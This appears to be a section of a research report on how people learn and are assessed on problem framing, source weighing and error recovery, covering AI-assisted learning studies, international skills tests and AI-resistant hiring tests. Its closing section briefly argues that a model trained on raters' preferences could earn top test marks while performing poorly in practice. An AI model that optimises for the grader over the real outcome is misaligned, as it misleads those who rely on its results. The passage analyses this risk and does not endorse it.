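There is less evidence on weighing sources. In 2022 the education researcher Sam Wineburg and his colleagues reported on six 50-minute lessons in the government classes of an American school district. Students learned a habit of professional fact-checkers, who leave an unfamiliar website almost at once and look up what others say about it. Compared with matched students who did not have the lessons, they improved significantly at judging whether a site was credible. This is only part of the skill, because a student who can dismiss an unreliable website may still not know what to do when two reliable sources conflict, like the interviews and job records in the retraining example.

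Training in error recovery has been studied for longer. In error management training, people learn a skill such as using new software by exploring it with little guidance, and instructors tell them to expect mistakes and learn from them. The usual alternative is to give learners steps that keep them from making mistakes. In 2008 the psychologists Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants and found an average advantage for error management training of 0.44 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.20 on tasks similar to the training and 0.80 on tasks with a different structure. This makes sense, because someone who has only followed steps has had little practice working out what to do when the steps don't fit.

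Manu Kapur's "productive failure" applies a similar idea to schoolwork by having students attempt a problem before they are taught how to solve it. Before a lesson on standard deviation, for example, students get several footballers' scoring records and have to invent a way to measure who is most consistent. Most of their methods fail, and the teacher then explains the standard one and compares it with theirs. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies that compared solving problems before instruction with solving them after it. Students who solved problems first did better by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, which puts the average one ahead of about 64% of those who had the lesson first.

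Early gains can fade, however. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, had undergraduates attempt problems with an AI system before a lesson, then randomly assigned them to different kinds of practice over seven weeks. Students who had to recall the material at intervals did better at the end than those who used AI to study however they liked.

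### Does practice in one field help in another?

There is a strong case that framing depends on knowledge of the field. Chi and colleagues' physics students could recognise what kind of problem they had only once they knew the principles used to solve such problems. The analyst in the retraining example needed to know that employment registers can stop at a city boundary to find the fault in the job records quickly. If most good framing is like this, a general course in asking questions would teach very little, and students who want to frame medical problems should study medicine.

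Supporters of general habits reply that some moves help almost everywhere, such as asking what a figure is being compared with, or what result would show that an idea is wrong. Many experts never make these moves. The founders' results fit this argument, since the same method helped across a combined sample of businesses that ranged from food services to software. But the founders applied it to their own businesses, and those in the three later trials had an average of about four and a half years of experience in their industry. The trials therefore show that a general method adds something to knowledge of a field, but not what it would do for someone without that knowledge.

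In 1988 the psychologists Darrin Lehman and Richard Nisbett and the legal scholar Richard Lempert tested transfer more directly. They gave graduate students everyday problems that called for statistical reasoning, such as recognising that an unusually good result is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. Psychology students improved greatly over two years of training, while chemistry students did not. The psychology students had spent those years working with messy data about people, in which chance and poor comparisons often mislead, and the habit of watching for these problems carried over outside their courses. Some of the difference may come from the kind of student who chooses psychology, but that would have to affect how much students improved, not just where they started.

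Most of the studies behind Keith and Frese's result taught people to use software, and a task with a "different structure" was usually a harder job in the same program. The result is therefore weaker evidence of transfer to other fields than it may seem.

General habits probably carry over to new fields when people practise them on uncertain, varied material. But the habits with the best evidence are ways of testing a question that somebody has already asked. Learning to notice which question matters in hospital management or bus planning may still take years of work in that field, so it matters whether people who work with AI still learn from that experience.

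### What people learn when AI does part of the work

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software developers who had to learn Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

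According to Anthropic, which supported the research, developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code, the skill people need most if their job becomes supervising AI. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which in effect gave them error management training.

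Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked.

| How the developer worked | People | Quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
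| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began by asking questions, then let AI take over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, so they learned as much as the developers without AI. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

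Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect with school arithmetic. In their first experiment, people worked through twelve fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then three more without AI. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

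Much of that gap came from a flaw in the design, which Liu and colleagues corrected in a second experiment. In the first, they had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but a person who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. The exclusions removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

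A six-point drop after about 15 minutes would still matter if it built up over years, but the experiment can't show that it does. Pay did not depend on right answers, so people lost no money by giving up. The drop could also reflect brief disappointment at losing the assistant rather than a loss of skill. As with the programmers, the drop was concentrated among people who said they had asked for answers. That group solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for people who never had AI.

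### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments have found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later, again without AI, they were 3.9 points ahead, though chance could explain a gap of that size. Excluding students who admitted to breaking the rules roughly halves the immediate gain. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 earlier studies, so their result isn't unusual.

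Time limits may explain much of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, all students had the same amount of time and nearly all of them used it in full, so those with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading. Outside the laboratory, people can stop as soon as the work is done. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months as they began to use AI. Homework scores rose by 18%, and the time spent on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45, but scores in monthly exams without AI fell by 20% within six months.

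Strömberg and colleagues did not randomly assign students to use AI. They compared each student's results before and after starting to use it with those of students who never did, and a teenager who starts outsourcing homework may have been losing interest in school anyway. The fall in results is also very large for a single cause. But the pattern among AI users fits the time explanation. Four-fifths of them finished their homework implausibly fast and did badly in exams, while those who took as long as students without AI lost little.

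Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same AI tool. Random assignment gives much better evidence than comparing people who chose how to use it. Steering learners towards working through the material raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one, by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students in Turkey used either an ordinary chatbot or a version that gave hints written by teachers and withheld solutions. The ordinary chatbot improved their practice but lowered their scores in a later exam, and the version with hints prevented most of that drop. One of the two experiments that found no gain relied on written advice, which led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

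So the tool probably matters more than the warning. Learners also judge the effect of AI poorly, at least before they have tried it. Students whom Contractor and Reyes barred from using AI guessed that it would have raised their score by 25 points, more than six times the real gain.

Most of these studies measured knowledge of a topic rather than the ability to weigh evidence. An experiment at the University of Minnesota came closer to measuring that ability. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, about 100 law students either used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start or used it only to edit their finished work. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, says that students who used AI early, when they had to synthesise legal materials, did better in a later stage without it. They may have become better at legal reasoning,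 or they may just have understood that one problem better when the later stage began.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification (2026)* describes a more discouraging study, in which people judged claims more accurately with AI's help but became no better at judging them unaided over several sessions, and got worse at judging new claims straight after using it. The same review reports that after several hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before. Other things may have changed at those hospitals too, but the doctors were practising professionals, so the risk of losing skills may not be limited to beginners.

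### The missing junior loop

In many professions, people learn judgment by doing routine work under supervision. A junior analyst who cleans data for two years learns how often records are wrong, and becomes a senior analyst who doubts them. The "missing junior loop" is the risk that firms stop hiring juniors because AI does this work, leaving nobody to supervise the AI in fifteen years.

AI can also make it more expensive for firms to train juniors. Suppose a firm pays a junior $80,000 a year for work worth $60,000. Training that person costs the firm $20,000 a year, or $60,000 over three years. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the junior's work is worth only that much, and three years of training cost $225,000. The firm may still want to pay for the training, because an experienced analyst who can direct AI is worth more than before. But a rival that trained nobody can hire the analyst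 in the fourth year, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

This account predicts the fall in hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured, though AI may have caused only part of it. There is less evidence about the next step, the loss of skill. One reason, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), is that records of how people use AI at work mostly show them applying skills they already have and reveal little about whether anyone is forming new ones. The paper claims only that it would currently be hard to detect if AI were eroding learning on a large scale, not that this is happening.

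Existing expertise may also determine who learns from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, links signs of AI use to slower growth in skill, except among users on the rosters of elite contests. Both results would make the loop harder to repair, because the people who most need the practice would gain the least from practising with AI. But the evidence is mixed, since Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which adults with less education kept some of their gains once the AI was gone.

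Not all routine work teaches judgment. Few people think today's financial analysts are worse for never having recalculated figures by hand, as analysts did before spreadsheets. The work most worth protecting is probably the kind where a beginner makes a mistake, sees the consequence and has to find the cause, as the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study did when they worked without AI.

One reply to the worry is that AI could supply this practice directly. A model could invent a hundred cities with retraining schemes and plant a different fault in each city's data, such as a register that leaves out people who commute. A trainee could investigate several in a week and find out immediately what they had missed, whereas a junior in a real office might meet two such faults in a year and never hear about a third. Because the model planted the fault, it can mark the trainee's answer even when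 the task looks open-ended.

The reply is strongest for error recovery and weakest for choosing goals. A simulated mayor can be vague, but the program needs some rule for what the mayor wants, so the trainee is discovering a hidden goal, as in the games of ARC-AGI-3. Real mayors sometimes don't know what they want until an analyst shows them what is possible. A simulation also includes only the faults that somebody thought to add.

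The evidence so far is indirect. Strömberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. But physics courses have motivated students and problems with known answers, and neither this experiment nor the others here compared simulated practice with a real junior job.

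### Proposals for courses and junior jobs

Of the course ideas, teaching people to state a theory and test it has the best record, at least for adults working on a problem of their own. A university could easily adapt it by having students write down, before they open a chatbot, what they think the answer is and what would change their mind. Asking students to attempt a problem before the lesson also has good support. AI tutors that withhold answers have had encouraging but mixed results.

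Broader plans remain untested. Zhang (2026), in *Intellectual Stewardship*, proposes that students learn to govern intellectual work done by people and machines, including judging what knowledge is worth pursuing and which tools to use. This is close to intellectual agency, but the paper offers a set of principles, not an evaluated course. Selitskiy and Inoue (2025), in *Education Paradigm Shift To Maintain Human Competitive Advantage Over AI*, want schools to concentrate on what language models do badly. They assume that current technology cannot fix these weaknesses. If they are wrong, their curriculum could be out of date before its first students graduate.

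Employers could redesign junior jobs around the parts that seem to teach the most. Juniors could write the brief before an agent starts work, find the faults in its output before seeing a senior colleague's list, and do some projects without AI. These suggestions are extrapolations from short experiments. A firm that hires many graduates each year could test them by randomly assigning half to the redesigned job and half to the usual one, then comparing how everyone handles the same vague request two years later.

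## How could these skills be assessed?

It is hard to mark how well two groups of recruits handle the same vague request. An examiner can check in seconds that 520 ÷ 1,000 is 52%, but can't look up the right question to ask about a retraining scheme, because that depends on what the mayor will do with the answer. A question's quality may also take years to show, and experts disagree about it, as the researchers who judged proposals for Baig and colleagues did.

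Inconsistent marking makes test scores a less accurate measure of skill. Suppose people's ability to frame problems correlates at 0.5 with how well they later do at work, but two markers' scores correlate at only 0.4. One marker's scores would then correlate with work performance at 0.5 × √0.4, or about 0.32. Averaging six markers' scores raises their reliability to (6 × 0.4) ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 0.8, and the correlation with work performance to about 0.45. Six markers cost six times as much as one, so designers of large tests have usually made the task easier to mark instead.

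### Tests that supply the goal

In 2012, 44 countries and economies took a problem-solving test as part of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *What is Creative Problem Solving?* defines a problem as having a goal and not knowing how to reach it. That definition leaves out choosing the goal, which is the first part of problem formulation. The test questions also required no expert knowledge, although framing a real problem often depends on it.

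Some of the questions were interactive, so students had to find part of the information by trying things out. According to the OECD's *Creative Problem Solving* (2014), students in member countries solved an average of 44% of these questions and 47% of those that gave all the information at the start. Korean students solved 63% of the questions about understanding and representing a problem and 55% of those about using what they knew, while Colombian students solved 22% and 28%. The test can therefore distinguish how well students understand a problem from how well they carry out a solution, but only for problems whose goal someone else has set.

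PISA included tasks based on a method called MicroDYN, which Schoppek and Fischer (2015), in *Complex problem solving*, describe. Each task is a small simulated system, usually with three inputs and three outputs. The test-taker experiments with the inputs, draws a diagram of what affects what, and then tries to steer the outputs to set targets, all in about five minutes. In an invented example with two inputs, a gardener chooses daily amounts of water and fertiliser:

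height tomorrow = height today + 2 × water

leaf colour tomorrow = leaf colour today + 3 × fertiliser − water

The test-taker can't see these rules. Changing only the water makes the height rise and the colour fall, so the test-taker can draw an arrow from water to each. If both inputs change at once, the test-taker can't tell which input caused which change. If the target is to raise both outputs by 4 in one day, the answer is 2 units of each input.

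A computer can compare the diagram with the true rules and the outputs with their targets, so the scores are reliable. In *The Incremental Contribution of Complex Problem-Solving Skills (2019)*, a study of 671 employees, the scores explained another 3% of the differences in salary and 7% in job complexity after controlling for mental ability and education, but they did not improve predictions of job level.

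Researchers dispute what the scores mean. Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017) argue in *When Less Is Less* that solving several simple systems is different from solving a complex one, and that the method is useful only for studying specific aspects of problem solving. Earlier simulations were much larger. In the early 1980s, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues had people act as mayor of Lohhausen, a simulated town with some 2,000 variables, and told them to look after its prosperity. The players had to work out what prosperity meant, which is much closer to problem formulation, but the researchers also had to decide what it meant before they could score anyone.

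The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) added a test of "adaptive problem solving" in 2023. *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* includes a sample question in which people use a map to plan a drive that gets a child to school on time, picks up groceries and ends at home by a deadline. When obstacles appear, they have to find another route. The designers classified 19 of the 65 questions in the pool as mainly about defining the problem, meaning building a mental picture of the situation. The sample question gives people the three errands and the deadlines.

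The OECD's *Adult problem solving skills* reports that people who score one standard deviation higher on the problem-solving test tend to earn about 7% more per hour, a slightly smaller difference than for literacy or numeracy. People under 35 had the highest average scores in 30 of the 31 participating countries and economies. If the test measured judgment that people build up at work, older workers should do better, as Deming's work on earnings would suggest. Younger people's better schooling could hide some of that advantage, but the test seems to measure quick reasoning more than judgment.

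The survey comes closer to testing error recovery in a numeracy question where someone has entered wrong values into a wallpaper calculator and the test-taker has to find and correct them. But the test-taker knows from the question that there is an error, and in real work people often miss errors that nobody has pointed out.

### Tests that ask for ideas

In the 2022 PISA test of creative thinking, students spent an hour writing or drawing ideas in response to questions with no single correct answer. In one question in the OECD's *Measuring creative thinking*, frogs are disappearing from a river downstream of a city. Students had to suggest two testable causes other than pollution, then improve an experiment that tested whether pollution was to blame. For the first part, markers gave full credit for any two plausible causes that were different enough from each other, whether or not either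 was right.

Full credit for the second part went only to original improvements, meaning ideas that few other students had. Comparing the frogs with an unaffected group was a common suggestion, so on its own it earned partial credit, while checking for invasive species earned full credit. Yet the analyst of the retraining scheme needed a comparison group most. Scoring by rarity may be reasonable in a test of creativity, but in a test of problem formulation it would penalise people for taking an obvious and essential step.

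Staff also had to revise the scoring after the data came in. According to the OECD's *The construction of the reporting scale and data adjudication for creative thinking*, scores on different questions correlated weakly with one another. Staff dropped four questions, changed which ideas counted as conventional on 14 others, and threw out most answers submitted within 15 seconds. They then reported results on a coarse scale from 0 to 60, partly to signal that the scores were less reliable than PISA's other scores. The OECD's *From data to insights* reports that students' creative thinking scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.67 with their scores in mathematics, reading and science, so they share about 44% of their variation with scores in any one of those subjects.

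The OECD's *Seven Questions About Creativity and Creative Thinking* describes a later project in which more than 100 judges rescored nearly 38,000 of the answers. The judges gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7, then separate marks for appropriateness, originality and value. The separate marks explained about 66% of the variation in the overall marks. The rest is either noise or an aspect of creativity that the criteria missed. Appropriateness counted most towards the overall mark in Greece, Colombia, Chile and Korea, while originality usually counted most elsewhere. Of the students who completed at least three tasks, only 8% scored high on three or more, which suggests that the skill depends heavily on the kind of task.

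Under the rules in the OECD's *PISA Rescoring project*, two judges marked the same 100 answers and discussed their differences until their scores correlated above 0.75. One of them then marked the rest alone. This is a sensible way to save money, but the judges agreed partly because they had trained together.

Psychologists' problem-finding tasks come closest to assessing the missing first step. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels watched what art students did before drawing. In other studies, people read about a messy situation and restate the problem in as many ways as they can, and raters score them for quality and originality. In 1991, Shawn Okuda, Mark Runco and Dale Berger asked schoolchildren to name problems from their own lives. The children's scores were a better predictor of the creative activities they reported than standard tests of inventing ideas. These tasks are short and cheap to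 run, but nobody goes on to solve the problems, so a question that sounds clever can score higher than one that would have been more fruitful to pursue.

| Instrument | Defining the problem | Choosing methods | Combining unlike evidence | Recovering from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISA 2012 problem solving | Representing it only | Partly | No | Partly |
| Simulated systems | Representing it only | Yes, on a small scale | No | Partly, since misses are visible |
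| PISA 2022 creative thinking | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| PIAAC problem solving | Representing it only | Partly | No | Partly, since obstacles are visible |
| Problem-finding tasks | Yes | No | No | No |

None of them tests whether people can weigh interviews against a database, or whether they notice a fault that nobody has mentioned. PIAAC's literacy test includes questions that draw on several texts, but those questions have right answers. Caplin and colleagues' game about assigning workers also gives players the goal.

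### Hiring tests when candidates can use AI

The problem is more urgent for employers, because candidates may have a model do the test. The most detailed account is Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), which describes how Anthropic's own models kept beating the company's test for performance engineers, who make software run faster. Candidates speed up a slow program for a simulated chip. The score is the number of clock cycles the program takes, so nobody has to judge the result. Candidates may use AI, as they would at work. More than 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024.

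By May 2025, over half of the candidates would have scored higher by leaving everything to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume started a new version of the test at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. The new version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score, which came from someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

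After passing Anthropic's threshold in under an hour, Opus 4.5 stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most people do, that a memory limit made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick it had missed. Setting a test of success is part of problem formulation, and Hume could supply one only because the achievable count was already known.

Hume considered banning AI, but a ban would be hard to enforce. Another option was to require candidates to do much better than Claude does alone, but people who spend half the time reading the problem might never catch up with a model that is already working. Hume instead tried a harder problem from real work, which Opus 4.5 solved when it had longer to think. The version that worked consists of odd puzzles in a tiny, restrictive programming language with no debugging tools. Candidates have to decide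 whether building such tools is worth the time.

To keep the test ahead of the model, Hume made it much less like the job. The engineers' remaining work includes difficult debugging, designing systems and working out how to verify them, which Hume says are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. These are close to the skills that should gain value if the argument about intellectual agency is right.

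Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* describes the same cycle at another company. Opus 4.5 almost solved its new take-home test in one attempt. Elicit now looks for people who can review AI-written code properly, and says it is easy to notice when someone lacks that skill.

Hume gives some evidence that the results predict job performance. He reports that an early top scorer quickly did important work, that several of the best engineers were hired straight from university based on their test results, and that scores on the new version match the quality of candidates' past work. But he gives no correlation, and the company can't observe how rejected candidates would have performed. For comparison, a 2022 reanalysis by the psychologist Paul Sackett and his colleagues estimated the correlation with job performance at about 0.33 for work samples and 0.42 for structured interviews.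 The studies they reanalysed were done before candidates could use a capable AI.

Universities face a similar choice between realism and control. The University of Sydney has divided assessment into supervised "secure" tasks and "open" tasks in which students may use AI. It relies on the secure tasks to confirm what students can do, because a marker who sees only a polished report can't tell who did the thinking. Asking students to defend their work aloud would help, but 20-minute sessions for a class of 200 would take about 67 hours. These policies are also too new for anyone to know whether marks on open tasks predict anything about graduates' careers.

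### An invented test

The retraining example could be turned into a test of all four capacities. Candidates could get three hours, any AI tools they like, and an email from the mayor that says, "Is the retraining scheme working? I need something for Thursday's budget meeting." They could email the mayor up to three questions, which an examiner would answer.

The file contains the contractor's brochure advertising the 70% figure, a cost sheet, and notes from interviews with thirty dropouts. The planted fault is in the main table of job records, which uses the city's register for people who enrolled and the statewide register for the comparison group. Nothing in the file points this out, but an appendix holds the statewide records for everyone, so a candidate who spots the fault can correct it.

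Dana asks how many people have jobs because of the scheme, and what each extra job costs. She finds the fault, redoes the comparison and reports a gain of 8 points at $25,000 a job. Eli asks whether the city should renew the contract, cut it or redesign it. He sees that the interviews contradict the records but can't work out why, so he reports a gain of 2 points, says he doesn't trust the figure, and advises the mayor to have the records checked before cutting anything. Two raters mark each part out of ten.

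| Part | Dana, rater 1 | Dana, rater 2 | Eli, rater 1 | Eli, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question posed | 9 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Method defended | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Weighing of sources | 7 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Handling of the fault | 10 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 34 | 27 | 21 | 31 |

The first rater would hire Dana and the second would hire Eli. The separate marks show that the largest share of their disagreement, 8 points out of 17, comes from the question posed. The first rater wants a question that data can answer, and the second wants one that matches the mayor's decision. With only the totals, the disagreement would look like carelessness. An examiner could settle it by fixing in advance what the mayor really wants, but then the test would no longer measure whether candidates can choose a goal.

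Pairwise comparison prevents harsh or generous scoring from distorting the results, because raters don't give scores. A rater reads two reports and says which would have been more useful, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a ranking. With 20 candidates, 100 comparisons would be enough to compare each report ten times, whereas comparing every possible pair would take 190. The method shows disagreement between raters but doesn't resolve it. If seven of twelve raters preferred one report to another, that would be weak evidence that it was better, since tossing a coin twelve times gives at least seven heads 39% of the time.

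A log of each session would help more with the fault. Eli's log might show that he asked an AI whether the records were complete, got a reassuring answer, and kept checking because three interviewees had named their employers. The first rater might then raise Eli's score of 3. Dana's log might show that she asked her AI to look for inconsistencies and it immediately found the two registers. If any candidate could get the same result by typing the same request, her score of 10 would be weak evidence of her own skill. The examiners could give the whole test to a current model ten times and drop any part on which it always does well. However, candidates who know that somebody will read their logs may perform for the reader, and examiners who use a model to read long logs take on its biases.

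To find out whether the scores predict job performance, a firm could test everyone it hires, hide the scores from their managers and compare them with performance two years later. With 100 recruits, a measured correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47.

### Can models learn whatever examiners can score?

A test that can be marked reliably can also be used to train AI systems. Following the economist Daron Acemoglu, the OECD's *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies* distinguishes two ways for these systems to learn. A system can learn from the results of its own actions, and overtake experts, when there is a dependable measure of success. Otherwise it can only imitate people, and tends to end up near the average. Building a good test for a skill therefore makes it easier for AI systems to learn that skill from their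 own results.

Hume's results show this happening even without training. Opus 4.5 got the program down to 1,790 clock cycles in a casual session, 1,579 after two hours in a system that let it keep trying, and 1,487 after eleven and a half hours. With an improved version of that system, it reached 1,363. The fastest human solution, with no time limit, was still substantially better than anything Claude had achieved. Chen and colleagues' agents came to outperform researchers' ideas in a similar way.

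Pairwise comparison, which fixes unreliable marking, also records people's choices between two answers, the same kind of data that AI companies already use to train chatbots. One employer's test would yield only a few hundred choices, far fewer than the 700,000 pairs of papers used in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. A testing company with a million candidates a year could collect enough to train a model. Catalini and colleagues' "codifier's curse" would then apply to examiners as well as experts.

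A good objection to this argument is that a model trained on raters' choices learns what raters like, which may differ from what works, as it did when Dell'Acqua and colleagues' consultants used AI. A model could therefore get top marks on a test of framing and still be poor at helping mayors. The test would then stop working for employers who allow AI, because every candidate could submit a report that earns top marks, but the human skill would keep its value. If the marks came from real outcomes, such as whether the mayor's decision turned out well, the test would be more likely to stop working at the same time as the skill stopped being scarce.

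Supervised tests without AI would keep measuring people's own abilities for longer, though the relationship between scores and pay could change. In 2022, experts judged that AI could already answer about 80% of the literacy questions in the OECD's adult survey, but the survey is still a good measure of how well adults read.

Anthropic's experience is the best guide to how long a test that allows AI stays useful. The first version of its test lasted about 16 months and the second lasted several months. An employer could slow the loss of usefulness by inventing a new city and a new fault for each round and keeping the marked reports private. But scores from different years would then be comparable only if some questions stayed the same, and those questions would be the first to leak.

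The parts of the invented test would probably stop being useful at different times. The mark for handling the fault would stop being useful early, because anyone can generate thousands of files with known faults and check automatically whether a model finds them. The mark for the question posed would probably stay useful longest, but the two raters disagreed most on that mark.
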